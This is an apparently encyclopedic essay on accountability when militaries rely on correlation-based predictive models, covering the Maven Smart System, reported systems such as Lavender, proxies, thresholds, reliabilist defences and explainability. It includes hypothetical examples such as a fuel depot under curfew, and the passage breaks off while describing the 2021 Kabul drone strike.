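# Correlation-based predictive models and accountability in military decisions

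## How pattern-finding models entered military decisions

Armed forces and intelligence agencies collect far more data than their staff can read, so they use statistical models to search it. One model may mark a shape in a satellite image as a missile launcher. Another may flag a phone's owner as a likely courier for an armed group, or estimate where insurgents will attack next week. Most of these models are correlation-based, which means they predict one thing from other things that occurred with it in past data, without representing what causes what. Such a model can be right even when nobody, including its builders, knows why, so an officer who acts on it may find the decision hard to explain to a superior, a court or the relatives of the dead. Researchers disagree about where the problem lies. Some hold that a correlation gives a commander no usable reason. Others think a good test record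 is reason enough to rely on a model. A third group blames organisations, which can lose track of who decided what with or without such software.

### Correlation and causation

Two things are correlated when they tend to occur together, or to rise and fall together. One causes the other when changing the first would change the second. For example, the needle of a household barometer drops before a storm because the low air pressure that brings storms also moves the needle, so a person who knows nothing about weather can use it to predict rain fairly well. But holding the needle in place would not stop the rain. The prediction also fails if someone carries the barometer up a mountain, because air pressure falls with height and the needle drops even in fine weather. With a causal model, which describes which factors produce which, the person would have been able to anticipate both results.

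In the early 2010s, some enthusiasts for "big data" argued that this old distinction had lost much of its importance. The best-known version of the argument came from the academic Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and the journalist Kenneth Cukier in their 2013 book *Big Data*. They argued that researchers used to need theories to fill the gaps left by small samples, but that with data on nearly everything, it would often be enough to know what happens without knowing why. *Defense Intelligence Analysis in the Age of Big Data* (Symon and Tarapore, 2015) uses the common shorthand "n = all" for the strong form of this idea, in which the data cover the whole population and nobody has to infer anything from a sample.

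Google Flu Trends was a favourite example of correlation-based prediction. Launched in 2008, it estimated the level of flu in the United States from what people typed into Google's search engine. It delivered its figures a week or two before the official ones and used no theory of how flu spreads. In the winter of 2012–13, its estimate of flu-related visits to doctors was about twice the official figure. David Lazer and three colleagues, writing in *Science* in 2014, pointed to changes that Google had made to its search engine and to search terms that rose every winter at the same time as flu. They also found that the search data still improved forecasts when combined with the official counts, so the episode is evidence against relying on correlations alone, but not against using them.

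Van Puyvelde, Coulthart and Hossain (2017), in *Beyond the buzzword*, trace intelligence agencies' interest in pattern-finding methods to two American failures: missing the plot behind the attacks of 11 September 2001, and wrongly concluding that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Officials hoped that data would make up for weak or absent human sources. Van Puyvelde and colleagues think data can help mostly with questions of who, what, where and when. It helps much less with why, because the methods find correlations, not causes.

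Whether correlation is enough depends on how the intelligence will be used. Symon and Tarapore accept that it may suffice in some fields, but argue that intelligence customers want to change what happens and so must know which actions would change it. Their example is the fighting in Ukraine and Iraq in 2014, when separatists and Islamic State militants posted about their own campaigns on Twitter and YouTube. Those posts, combined with other surveillance, could show where the fighters were, what they had and whom they knew, but would have added little about what they planned to do. Still, many military questions do not require an explanation of causes, and a gunner who wants to know whether a vehicle is a tank does not need to know why it is there.

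### Three uses

Military officers used decision support systems long before these included pattern-finding models. This software analyses data and gives a human decision-maker findings, predictions or recommendations. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, date these systems to the 1970s, when they relied on elaborate decision trees written by hand. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, mention a formula that works out an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. The formula always gives the same answer for the same inputs, and anyone can check the calculation. Machine learning replaced much of this hand-written rule-making with training. Developers show a program many examples, and the program adjusts its internal settings, which nobody writes and few people can read, until its outputs fit the examples.

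The use with the longest record in the Pentagon's main AI programme is recognising objects in imagery. People label thousands of pictures as "truck", "aircraft" and so on, and the model picks up which arrangements of pixels go with which label. This is correlation through and through, yet it is the least troubling case for someone who must answer for the result, because a second person can look at the same picture and see whether there is a truck in it. (A blurred thermal image at night is less obliging.)

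Pattern-of-life analysis means inferring who someone is, or what a place is used for, from repeated movements, contacts and habits. Nadibaidze and colleagues describe models that use a person's contacts to predict whether he has links with a terrorist organisation, or how senior he is within it. The US National Security Agency (NSA) scored people in Pakistan from phone records in this way under a programme called SKYNET. The analyst sees only calls, masts and times in these records, and the claim that someone is a courier comes from the model's comparison of his records with other people's.

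Models also forecast an enemy's actions or the consequences of one's own. In one NSA project that Van Puyvelde and colleagues describe, analysts combined phone conversations, military events, road traffic, public opinion and potato prices to predict where insurgents would attack. A former official said that the predictions improved as analysts added data. A senior CIA official claimed in 2016 that the agency could in some cases anticipate social unrest three to five days ahead. Neither claim came with published error rates. Van Puyvelde and colleagues illustrate a long-standing worry about such forecasts with an example from the psychologist Paul Meehl. A formula may predict very well whether a certain professor will go to the cinema on a given night, but still be wrong when he has just broken his leg, because it doesn't account for injuries.

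Past patterns may be enough to predict what an enemy will do, but it is harder to predict the result of one's own action, such as how the enemy will respond if a bridge is bombed. That is a causal question, whatever method the software uses to answer it. Physics and weapons tests supply much of the causal knowledge needed to predict blast damage, but much less is known about how an adversary will respond. Nadibaidze and colleagues found few public details, as of September 2024, about the use of AI at the strategic level, where such questions mostly arise.

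These uses differ enough that an objection to one type of system often fails against another, which is why Wood and colleagues want people to stop criticising "military AI" in general. Specialists have also tended to focus on different aspects of the subject depending on their field. *Data Science in Military Decision-Making* (2024), a review of 158 peer-reviewed articles, found that 92% of those in formal-science journals, which publish models and algorithms, concentrated on opportunities, while 59% of those in social-science journals concentrated on risks. The reviewed articles with a military subject included no quantitative study that focused on risks.

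### One truck, from camera to commander

The Maven Smart System, the US military's main platform for combining intelligence data and developing targets, brings most of these uses together. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon set up in 2017 to search drone video that its analysts had no time to watch. Google supplied some of the early technology and withdrew after its employees protested in 2018. The software company Palantir then became the main industrial partner. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, has reconstructed how the platform works from demonstrations, interviews and unpublished Palantir documents. Its paper *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* gives enough detail to follow a single item of data through the platform.

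Suppose a drone films a truck carrying a missile launcher, parked beside a warehouse. The video enters the platform alongside satellite images, radar signals, intercepted communications, and the positions and supplies of friendly units. US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. A computer-vision model finds the truck in the video and puts a labelled yellow box around it on the user's screen. According to Nadibaidze and colleagues, blue boxes mark places that forces must not strike, such as civilian infrastructure.

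An analyst now checks the label and can compare it with data from the other sources on that spot. If the analyst keeps the label and an officer selects the truck as a target, an algorithm proposes aircraft or other units that could hit it and ranks them. The officer compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. A commander then approves or refuses the strike. If it is approved, the order goes out through the same interface and a drone films the result. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, joined the platform in late 2024. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes commanders using them to list targets by type, rank the lists by strategic importance, and produce new lists within minutes of receiving damage reports.

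Only some of these steps involve a correlation-based model. Much of Project Maven's software moves data out of incompatible formats and onto one map. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first directed the project, told an interviewer that analysts used to spend about 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. So when something goes wrong, the fault may lie in a model's label, in an old record that the platform displayed accurately, or with the person who looked at both.

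US officials insist that people make every decision to strike. After Maven helped find targets for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria in February 2024, Central Command's chief technology officer stressed that people had double-checked its recommendations. CSIS claims that the platform speeds up targeting with no loss of rigour or judgement. Its evidence is that, in exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of roughly 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had drawn on more than two thousand. This shows a large saving in staff, but not how often the cell identified its targets correctly.

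In *Maven's dawn*, from the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) examined early uses of the technology in US operations in Somalia and found that civilian harm increased when it was introduced. The study found no evidence that the technology had reduced harm. The correlation does not show that the technology caused the increase.

The Maven Smart System has spread very quickly. It had a little over 20,000 users in May 2025. Harper (2026) reports in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* that a senior Pentagon official, speaking at a conference, put the number at about 50,000 in January 2026 and above 100,000 that September. The official said the war with Iran was the main reason for the growth. At the same conference, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, credited Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of about one every four minutes.

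Every US combatant command was using the Maven Smart System by March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). That month the deputy defense secretary ordered the Pentagon to make it a program of record, meaning a formally approved purchase with an established place in the budget. Since 1 October the Marine Corps has offered accounts to authorised personnel at every level of the commands covered (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*). The Coast Guard is now pursuing the system too (Harper, 2026, *Coast Guard’s updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System*). Besides targeting, its uses now also include logistics, readiness and budgeting (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*).

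### What an auditor would need to know

Accountability means that an identifiable person or body must explain and justify a decision to others, such as a superior officer, a court or a parliament, who can judge it and impose consequences. Traceability is a narrower concept, meaning the ability to follow a decision back through the people, models and data that produced it. Either can exist without the other, as when a minister resigns over a strike that nobody can reconstruct, or an agency keeps complete logs that no outsider reads.

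An auditor examining the strike on the truck would need to establish, among other things, what data went in. Data lineage is the record of where each piece of data came from, how old it is and how anyone changed it. Here it includes the date of the video and the age of the list of protected sites on the same screen. A preliminary military assessment of the strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, pointed to maps that still showed a former military site. Problems with data lineage are much older than machine learning. During the Vietnam War, Robert McNamara's Pentagon judged its progress by counts of enemy dead, and Van Puyvelde and colleagues cite McNamara's admission that South Vietnamese officials had falsified much of the data. A model trained on such counts would have reproduced the falsehoods.

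The auditor also has to find out what the system and the people did, so a decision record should store what the system showed, which model version produced it, and what each person then did and why. The record would include the label on the yellow box, any score beside it, the name of the analyst who accepted the label, the alternatives on the screen, and the time of the commander's approval.

Justification means the reasons for believing that this truck was what the decision took it to be. Complete lineage and records do not supply those reasons. A log might show that a certain version of the model gave the truck a score of 0.91 at 14:06 and that a captain accepted the label at 14:07, but not why anyone should have believed that the truck carried a launcher. If there is a clear video, the auditor can easily find those reasons by watching it.

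Traditional intelligence reporting has rules for describing sources, reasoning and uncertainty. After the attacks of 2001 and the mistaken 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons, Congress required checks on the quality of analysis. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, then issued Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 203 in 2007. *ICD 203* sets five standards for every analytic product, one of which consists of nine rules of tradecraft. Analysts must describe the quality and credibility of their sources, data and methods, explain how uncertain they are, and separate the underlying information from their own assumptions and judgements. They must also consider alternatives, argue clearly, and explain whether and why a judgement has changed since the last report. A companion directive, ICD 206, requires analysts to cite the reports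 behind a judgement and describe what a reader should know about the sources' reliability.

Under these rules, a report on the truck might cite the drone video and an intercepted call, note that the caller had been right before, judge it likely that the truck carried a launcher, and add that it could be a crane. Such a report covers lineage and justification but only part of the decision record, because the commander's choice comes later and belongs in orders and operations logs. The rules let a reader find the weak step in an analyst's reasoning, though the analyst can still be wrong.

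Such a report is harder to write about a man whom a model has scored from his phone records. The analyst can cite the records, name the model and, if good test results exist, use them to express the uncertainty, but the argument is difficult to make. The analyst can write that the man's calls and journeys resemble those of known couriers, and give the percentage of cases in which such a resemblance has been right. However, a salesman who works the same towns may produce the same pattern, and a reader cannot tell from the score whether the man is a courier or a salesman.

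## The view that a correlation gives no reason a commander can answer for

Suppose a commander orders a strike on a man because his phone records resemble a courier's, and the man turns out to have been a salesman. Critics of correlation-based targeting think the commander has no good answer when asked why the man was taken for a courier. The commander can report the resemblance and the model's score, but cannot say what about the man would have made him a courier. In the critics' view, a commander who lacks that reason cannot answer for the decision.

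Blanchard and Taddeo (2023) set out much of this case in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence for Intelligence Analysis*. They drew their themes from 87 articles and sorted the ethical problems into five groups, one of which pairs explainability with accountability. They argue that the people who wrote older decision trees by hand can say which branch led to a result and take responsibility for it, but that nobody can do this for a neural network, a common type of trained model. Because intelligence can lead to decisions with severe consequences, they hold that agencies must be able to justify and explain it. They cite a House of Lords committee which declared in 2018 that no AI system should have a substantial impact on someone's life unless it can explain its decisions fully. They also cite a report for the US government in which the consultancy Deloitte argued that analysts need enough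 trust in their tools to "stand behind their assessments even when powerful people may disagree".

The review gathers arguments and does not measure how often analysts or commanders fail to explain themselves. It draws on work on predictive policing because few scholars had written about AI in intelligence analysis.

Lawyers have extended the argument from the analyst to the commander. Under the law of armed conflict, a commander is expected to judge each attack in its own circumstances, and a score derived from other cases may reveal little about those. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini argue in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* that time pressure, limited human attention and opaque software leave the commander with a marginal role in a decision that is formally still the commander's own. *AI Decision Support Systems*, from the Institute for AI Policy and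 Strategy, a think tank, adds that the software shapes the options before the human gets involved, so even a commander who chooses carefully among six proposed targets has not decided which six to consider. Few lawyers expect a commander to understand the code, but many want the commander to have a general grasp of how the system works, some explanation of the particular output and an account of how the staff used it.

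### How the reasons drop out

The loss happens in stages that can each look sensible, beginning with signs that mean little by themselves. In April 2024, the Israeli magazine *+972* reported that Israel's army had used a system called Lavender to rate most residents of Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be active in the military wing of Hamas or in Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The reported signs included being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and changing address often. The facts are in dispute, and Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, uses the report as an illustration without vouching for it.

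Weak signs can add up, even though no analyst would recommend a strike on a man just because he had changed his phone. In Wolf's hypothetical example of ten signs, each sign alone makes a person only slightly more likely to be a target, but someone who shows all ten is a target with a probability of 90%. With nine signs the probability is 80% or 75%, depending on which one is missing, and with eight it may be 70%. Other facts can greatly lower the probability. In one version of the example, being female cuts it to 0.1%.

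Critics have to accept that weak signs can be useful in combination. Courts convict people on circumstantial evidence, which works in much the same way. But a prosecutor can tell the jury how each piece bears on the charge and which innocent explanation it rules out, and an analyst cannot do this with a score made from hundreds of signs whose weights depend on one another. Wolf thinks a human operator probably could not retrace every step that led to a classification, especially in the time that military operations allow. The more realistic check is a plausibility test, in which the operator looks at the proposed target and perhaps some of the data and judges whether the target looks right.

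The score then moves up the chain of command, usually without its assumptions. A figure of 90% describes people like those in the training data, in the conditions of that time. Whether it puts someone on a target list also depends on the threshold somebody set. In another of Wolf's examples, people who show every sign are targets 99% of the time, but only half of the real targets show every sign. A lower threshold would catch more of the real targets and also more civilians. Choosing the threshold therefore means choosing how many civilians to put at risk, and a commander who sees only a list of suspected militants may not know that anyone made this choice. Blanchard and Taddeo cite interviews in which intelligence analysts worried that AI platforms would also lose the context that analysts usually pass on by word of mouth.

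When the commander approves the strike, he or she may have little information except the score. If asked later why the army attacked this man, the commander can say that the man scored 90 and the threshold was 85. If asked why a score of 90 meant anything, the commander can point to the system's test record, if it has one. Some philosophers, called reliabilists, would accept that answer because they think a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. The critics think it is the wrong kind of answer because it is about the system rather than the man, and would be the same for everyone with that score, including the one in ten who is a civilian.

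Viveros Álvarez (2024), in *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support*, complains that armed forces avoid accountability for civilian deaths by saying they believed the system was reliable. Bellaby (2024), in *The ethical problems of ‘intelligence–AI’*, describes "tech-washing", a related habit of defending a result as unbiased because it came from mathematics. Bellaby thinks secrecy makes matters worse, because people do not know that an agency has scored them and so cannot point out a mistake, and colleagues inside a closed organisation are slow to question one another.

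These stages, pieced together from several writers, show how reasons could get lost and do not describe a known strike. The argument is still useful because it shows where to intervene. For example, an army could require every score to be reported with the threshold and the date of the training data.

### Signs that stand in for the thing sought

A proxy is something a model measures in place of what it cannot measure. Wolf contrasts proxies with legally determinative features, which are the facts that make someone a lawful target. If people are lawful targets because they are carrying ammunition for an armed group, software that detected them carrying it would rely on the same fact as the lawyers. Frequently changing phones does not make anyone a lawful target, but at most correlates with something that does.

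Armies have always relied on proxies, and some are excellent. Wolf's example is the uniform. A soldier is a lawful target because he belongs to the enemy's armed forces, whatever he is wearing, but in a conventional war the uniform is a very good guide to who belongs. A commander can also explain why it works, since the enemy issues uniforms to its soldiers and tries to stop anyone else from wearing them. Knowing this, the commander can also tell when to be careful, for instance after looters have emptied a store of uniforms.

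Changing address often is a much weaker sign. Militants may plausibly do it to avoid capture, but families also move when bombs destroy their homes. When a war displaces most of the population, frequent moves no longer distinguish militants from anyone else. A model trained on data from before the displacement would still treat frequent moves as suspicious.

Designers can choose a poor proxy without noticing. EMBERS, a forecasting system funded by the US intelligence community's research agency, predicted civil unrest, election results and disease outbreaks from news, social media and other open sources. To judge the mood of a text, it used a list of English words that American college students had rated for emotion in the 1990s. "Graduate" and "diploma" had some of the highest scores, which is unsurprising because the raters were students. But EMBERS was meant to gauge feeling in Latin America,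 where a translated word may not carry the same emotion. Blanchard and Taddeo, drawing on an analysis by the researcher Heather Roff, report that the developers never considered whether the list suited their purpose.

Training can also produce a proxy that nobody chose. Bellaby describes a program for finding curtains in pictures that looked first for a bed, because most of the training pictures with curtains showed bedrooms. Such a program may do well on other pictures of bedrooms but fail on pictures of offices. Viveros Álvarez gives two hypothetical military examples. In one, a system begins to treat all school buses as legitimate targets after fighters misuse one. In the other, a system identifies a man as a likely collaborator because he went to the same school as an enemy commander.

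### Three alerts from one phone

Several scores can look like independent evidence when they all come from one source. In a hypothetical case, one model scores a man's calls, another scores where his phone has been, and a third scores the people whose phones are often near it. All three flag him. One man in a hundred in the district belongs to an armed group, and each model flags members eight times as often as other men.

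Before any flag, the odds that he is a member are 1 to 99. One flag multiplies them by eight, which gives 8 to 99, or a probability of about 7%. If the three models were independent, the second and third flags would each multiply the odds by eight again, giving 512 to 99, or about 84%. But the models may tend to flag the same men because they all use data from the same phones. In the extreme case, if they always agree, the second and third flags add nothing and the probability is still about 7%. If this man bought his phone second-hand from a fighter, that one purchase could explain all three flags.

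A single model trained on all three kinds of record could learn that they overlap. But when separate models feed one screen, an officer who counts the alerts may count the same evidence more than once. The same problem arises when two informants repeat one rumour, and the citations that ICD 206 requires help readers to spot it. Readers of a bare score need the data lineage to tell whether three alerts represent three sources or one.

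### A fuel depot at night

Another invented example shows how a decision can be perfectly recorded and still lack reasons. An army is watching a fuel depot where, on a typical night, 40 of the 50 vehicles belong to an armed group. A model trained on those nights gives any vehicle at the depot after dark an 80% probability of belonging to the group, which is correct for those nights.

Then the authorities impose a curfew. Civilian drivers start leaving their vehicles at the depot overnight, so it now holds 400 civilian vehicles alongside the same 40. The true share is 40 out of 440, about 9%. The model uses only the place and the hour, which haven't changed, so it still scores every vehicle at 80%.

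A commander who orders strikes on ten of these vehicles would expect to hit about two civilian ones, but the likely number is nine. An auditor who later reruns the calculation from the log gets 0.80 again. The log records every computation, but it contains no reason that anyone could have checked on the night, because nobody had stated one.

Suppose instead that an analyst had written that vehicles at the depot after dark belong to the group because only its drivers dare to refuel at night. The analyst might have been wrong, but an officer who read that sentence and then heard about the curfew would have seen at once that the reason no longer held. The score of 0.80 depended on the same condition, but nobody had written it down. A stated reason is useful for accountability largely because other people can work out from it what would show it to be wrong.

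Bellaby argues that opaque processing reduces accountability, understandability and traceability. In the depot case, anyone can trace the decision and understand the model's rule, but the commander still cannot justify the strikes.

The example does favour the critics. The number of flagged vehicles would jump from 50 to 440 a night, so an officer who watched only the total would notice that something had changed. Patrols that checked a few vehicles would also soon find that the score was wrong, even if they had no theory of why vehicles gather at the depot. But both safeguards work only if someone uses them after the curfew starts and before the strikes.

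### Missing causes and opacity

Critics often conflate two complaints. One is that models are opaque, so nobody can follow how they get from the data to the score. The other is that they leave out causes, so nobody knows why the sign correlates with the thing sought, or when it will stop doing so. The depot model leaves out causes, but it is not opaque, because anyone can read its one short rule.

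Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, make a similar distinction for civilian uses such as credit scoring. They call a model inscrutable if people cannot understand it even when they can inspect it, and nonintuitive if people can understand its rules but cannot make sense of the statistical relationship behind them. People need an understandable description of an inscrutable model's rules, but for a nonintuitive model they need an explanation of why the rules are what they are. Selbst and Barocas think most laws and technical methods for explaining models deal only with inscrutability.

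The same is largely true of Blanchard and Taddeo's first remedy for opaque models. They recommend interpretable models, which show what they compute, and point out that these often perform about as well as complex ones on well-structured data. An interpretable model would not by itself have saved the drivers at the depot, because the model there was already very simple. But it might have helped indirectly. An officer who knows about the curfew and can see that the score depends only on place and hour could object. If the same rule lay somewhere among 110 million internal settings, as in the Google language model that Bellaby mentions, the officer would probably never find it. Opacity therefore makes missing causes more dangerous, because it keeps people from seeing where their local knowledge applies. Adding explanations to an opaque model may not solve this, as *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026)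 warns that models with such explanations can be just as opaque in practice. Causal models are an attempt to address the missing causes.

Blanchard and Taddeo also doubt prediction for reasons other than opacity. Terrorist attacks are fairly rare, the historical data are thin, and terrorists have no consistent profile. Their review found no example of AI successfully predicting an individual's terrorist activity. These are good reasons to distrust a score meant to identify future terrorists, even when the model's workings are clear. They also appeal to David Hume's problem of induction. However many black ravens someone has seen, the next one may be white. But this objection applies equally to an informant who has been right ten times, and to nearly everything else a commander might rely on, so it gives no reason to single out models.

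Selbst and Barocas argue that machine learning is most valuable when it finds true patterns that people would never have imagined, which seem strange rather than right or wrong. A commander who accepted only patterns with a plausible explanation would lose these, and might still accept false ones, because people are good at inventing plausible explanations. When intuition can't help people judge a pattern, Selbst and Barocas would look at how the developers built the model, including the options they considered and rejected. Records of careful work can sometimes justify relying on a rule that nobody can explain, though nobody at the depot would have learned about the curfew from them.

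### Where a correlation is good evidence

The objection is weak when a person can check the model's output by looking at the object it identified, as with the truck in the drone video. Blanchard and Taddeo describe a neural network that searched satellite images of about 35,000 square miles of south-eastern China for surface-to-air missile sites. It matched the 90% accuracy of human analysts and worked eighty times faster. Nobody can explain how the network picked out a particular site, and it contains no theory of air defence. But once an analyst has checked the image, a commander can cite the image instead of the model's score, so neither limitation matters much.

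An analyst's check has limits even for images. An analyst who checks only the sites that the network flagged will not see the ones it missed. The same problem arises with a model that marks schools and hospitals, and people may die if it misses one. An image can also show that a launcher stands beside a house, but not who is inside.

A score is also easier to defend if people use it only to decide where to look. An article in JUSTICE, the journal of the International Association of Jewish Lawyers and Jurists, states that the Israeli military confines AI systems to the early, intelligence-gathering phase of work on a target. Later stages include corroboration and review by legal advisers. If those stages produce a separate reason, such as video of a man loading rockets, the commander can cite the video. The report on Lavender describes a practice in which the operator checked only that the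 proposed target was male. The critics' objection applies fully to the practice in the report and hardly at all to the one in the article, so its force depends on which description is accurate. The corroboration must also be independent, because the case against the man is no stronger if the legal adviser reads a second summary of the same phone records.

People who receive leads from a model do not always give them much weight. Blanchard and Taddeo mention a US federal agency that tried an AI system for generating leads. Its investigators had little time, gave priority to the leads they had found themselves and rarely used the system's. This is the opposite of the blind acceptance that critics fear, and it shows that organisations differ in how they use a score to reach a decision.

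The amount of evidence a decision needs also depends on its consequences. Bellaby (2026), in *Developing an ethical framework for intelligence-AI*, links the harm an intelligence tool may do with a scale of justification that accounts for the size and closeness of the threat, the quality of the evidence and the target's own liability. On this view, the score at the depot would not be enough to destroy a vehicle, but it might be enough to send a drone for a closer look, even after the curfew, because a mistake would waste only an hour of flying time.

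The critics' view is most convincing when a strike depends on a score for something nobody can observe, such as a person's allegiance, rank or intentions. An army is also most likely to want a model in these cases, because it has no better way of finding out. The critics still have to answer Wolf's point that AI does not inherently mistake more civilians for targets than people do. If relying on scores led to fewer such mistakes than relying on analysts who can explain their judgments, a commander who insisted on reasons would kill more civilians.

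## The view that tested reliability matters more than explanation

Some philosophers and military researchers think commanders can rely on a model they cannot explain if testing shows that it works. People often rely on things they cannot explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain, because they could see that it did. Suppose an army tests two methods of identifying targets on the same 1,000 past cases. Analysts who can explain every choice get 850 right, and a model that nobody can explain gets 950 right. If the army chose the analysts because they can explain their choices, it would accept 100 more mistakes per 1,000 cases, and in a war some of those mistakes would kill people.

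This position draws on reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. A child who sees a dog in the garden is justified in believing it is there because eyesight is usually reliable in such cases, even though she knows nothing about how vision works.

### What makes an algorithm reliable

Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, applies reliabilism to software. He contrasts it with the demand for transparency, under which people may believe an output only if someone can show how the program's inner workings led to it. A reliabilist requires only that the algorithm usually produce true outputs over an appropriate range of cases. Evidence of this can come from outside the algorithm. Similarly, scientists trust a microscope because its makers applied the laws of optics, because its users know roughly what to expect under the lens, and because other scientists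 can accept or reject what they report.

Durán calls such evidence "reliability indicators" and sorts them into three types. The first is technical performance, which includes error rates, tests on data unlike the training data, and how developers collected and handled the data. Past failures matter too. Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose software gave patients overdoses, had poorly tested code, cryptic error messages and no backup to stop a software fault from doing harm. These flaws were reasons to distrust the machine, even for someone who had not found the bug.

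Durán wants more than a high test score. In 2016 the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on more than 1,850 identity photos to tell criminals from other people. Given one photo from each group, it would rate the criminal's photo as more criminal about 95% of the time. When the researchers assigned the labels at random, the network did no better than chance, which suggested that it had found a real pattern in the photos. Durán still thinks the network gives no grounds for believing that a particular man is a criminal, because it has no connection with what researchers know about crime or with the laws that define who is a criminal. He calls work of this kind "just a bunch of data analysis". His second type of indicator is therefore whether developers drew on established knowledge of the subject and on experts in it.

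The third is scrutiny by other specialists. In 2020, researchers using software from the company BenevolentAI proposed treating COVID-19 with baricitinib, an arthritis drug. Other scientists warned that it might weaken some patients' defences against viruses. Their argument was about the drug rather than the software, but it helped establish which patients doctors could rely on the software's suggestion for.

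Durán's reliabilism therefore requires much more than a good test score. A secret model that scores people from phone records would have difficulty meeting the third requirement because few outside specialists could examine it, even if it did well in tests and people who know how couriers operate had helped to build it. Durán also gives no general rule for weighing conflicting indicators, and "most of the time" is too low a standard for a strike, since a model that was right in 60% of cases would meet it.

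### Explanations in combat

If reliability can justify trust, a commander may not need explanations. In *Explainable AI in the military domain*, the philosopher Nathan Wood (2024) goes further and argues that explanations may do harm in combat. He borrows an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin about heatmaps, coloured overlays that show which parts of a picture influenced an image-recognition system's result. For a picture of a dog, the heatmap for "Siberian husky" looked almost the same as the one for "transverse flute". Someone who saw only the first would have thought the system recognised huskies for sensible reasons.

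Wood develops this argument in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, warning that explanations may not make a system less opaque in use. Even a better explanation, if short enough to read during a battle, would leave out many of the factors behind the output, while a full one might take a computer scientist to understand. Either way, officers may come to check only that an explanation is present. Wood adds that soldiers may lose more trust in a system whose explanations turn out to be wrong than in one that never offered any.

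Wood does think explanations help the engineers who design systems and look for faults in them. He tested none of this on soldiers and accepts that only research on real teams can show whether explanations help the people who use a system in the field.

### Treating a model like a military dog

Wood proposes instead that soldiers treat an opaque system as a handler treats a trained animal. The handler of a combat dog cannot say what goes on in its mind, but knows when it is likely to misbehave. Wood claims to recognise six kinds of sniffing in his dog, Buddy, including one that means there is food nearby and Buddy hopes to reach it first. A stranger could read a description of each kind and still not know what sniffing "faster than usual" looks like. An animal psychologist might understand dogs in general much better than Wood does but be worse at predicting Buddy's behaviour.

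Under this proposal, the handler would join the project while developers are still training the system, learn what data they use, and try to trick or break the system. In the field, the handler would decide whether the conditions suit the system and could refuse to use it. Afterwards, the handler would help technicians trace any faults. The handler would also be responsible for the results, much as a dog's handler is responsible for a bite, because the job includes judging when it is safe to let the dog off the leash.

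The comparison with dogs has limits, several of which Wood points out. When one dog makes a mistake, other dogs usually don't repeat it, but networked weapons that share a model can all make the same mistake. An enemy can also corrupt a model's training data. Soldiers may become too fond of their machines. One bomb-disposal soldier ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a damaged robot.

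A more serious difficulty is that handlers learn from feedback, which analysts may not get. A dog's handler soon finds out whether it was right to signal explosives, but an analyst may never find out whether a man killed as a courier was one. Years of working with a model could therefore make its handler more confident but no better at spotting its errors. Developers may also retrain a model every few weeks, which leaves the handler working with a slightly different model each time. And most users of the Maven Smart System cannot have helped to train its models. The proposal seems better suited to a small team with one weapon system than to a platform of that size.

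### When to use an opaque system at all

Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, start from the presumption that a commander should not use an opaque system. They decide when an exception makes sense by treating judgement as a limited supply that decisions, stress and tiredness use up. In their example, a commander watching an enemy mass its forces can handle the present threat herself, but a second front would overwhelm her. If one opens, and neither simpler software nor a colleague can take on some of the work, she may hand the system a narrow task, such as launching interceptors at incoming missiles, though she has delegated too much if she ends the day with plenty of judgement left.

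A commander who does not know what mistakes a system tends to make should not use it. One who knows a little may use it within tight limits, such as in one area for a few hours. Senior officers should not leave this decision to subordinates who lack the judgement to make it.

Wood and Rebera value human intuition because people notice things that nobody thought to put in a rule. In their example, a system flags a man as a threat, but a human reviewer watches the video and sees that he is unarmed. The reviewer can catch this error because a weapon is visible on video, but could not see whether someone is a courier. Their advice also depends on tired people knowing how tired they are. They recognise that this takes honesty and self-knowledge, which they hope military training can develop, but they offer no way to measure how much judgement someone has left.

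### People are opaque too

Soldiers trust one another without seeing into one another's minds, and Wood takes this as proof that trust has never required transparency. Human analysts also infer guilt from patterns. An experienced analyst may say that a car was "driving like a bomber's" but be unable to say what gave that impression. If asked months later, the analyst may sincerely offer a reason that came to mind only afterwards.

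Software is in some ways easier to examine than a human analyst. It can store every input it received, and a tester can run the same version on the same case again. The tester can change one fact, such as how long a man has owned his phone, and see whether the score changes. An analyst who remembers how a decision turned out cannot make it again under the same conditions. But testing software this way requires that someone kept the right records, while an investigator can ask a person about things that nobody recorded.

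The American drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 shows that people can badly misread a pattern. Three days earlier, a bombing at the airport had killed 13 US service members and at least 170 Afghan civilians. The Department of Defense's *August 29 Strike in Kabul 'Tragic Mistake'* (2021) summarises a later briefing on the strike by General Kenneth McKenzie, the head of US Central Command. Intelligence indicated that the Afghan branch of Islamic State was using a compound about six kilometres from the airport to plan attacks, and that a white vehicle would be involved in one of them. When a white vehicle arrived at the compound that morning, observers began to follow it from the air.

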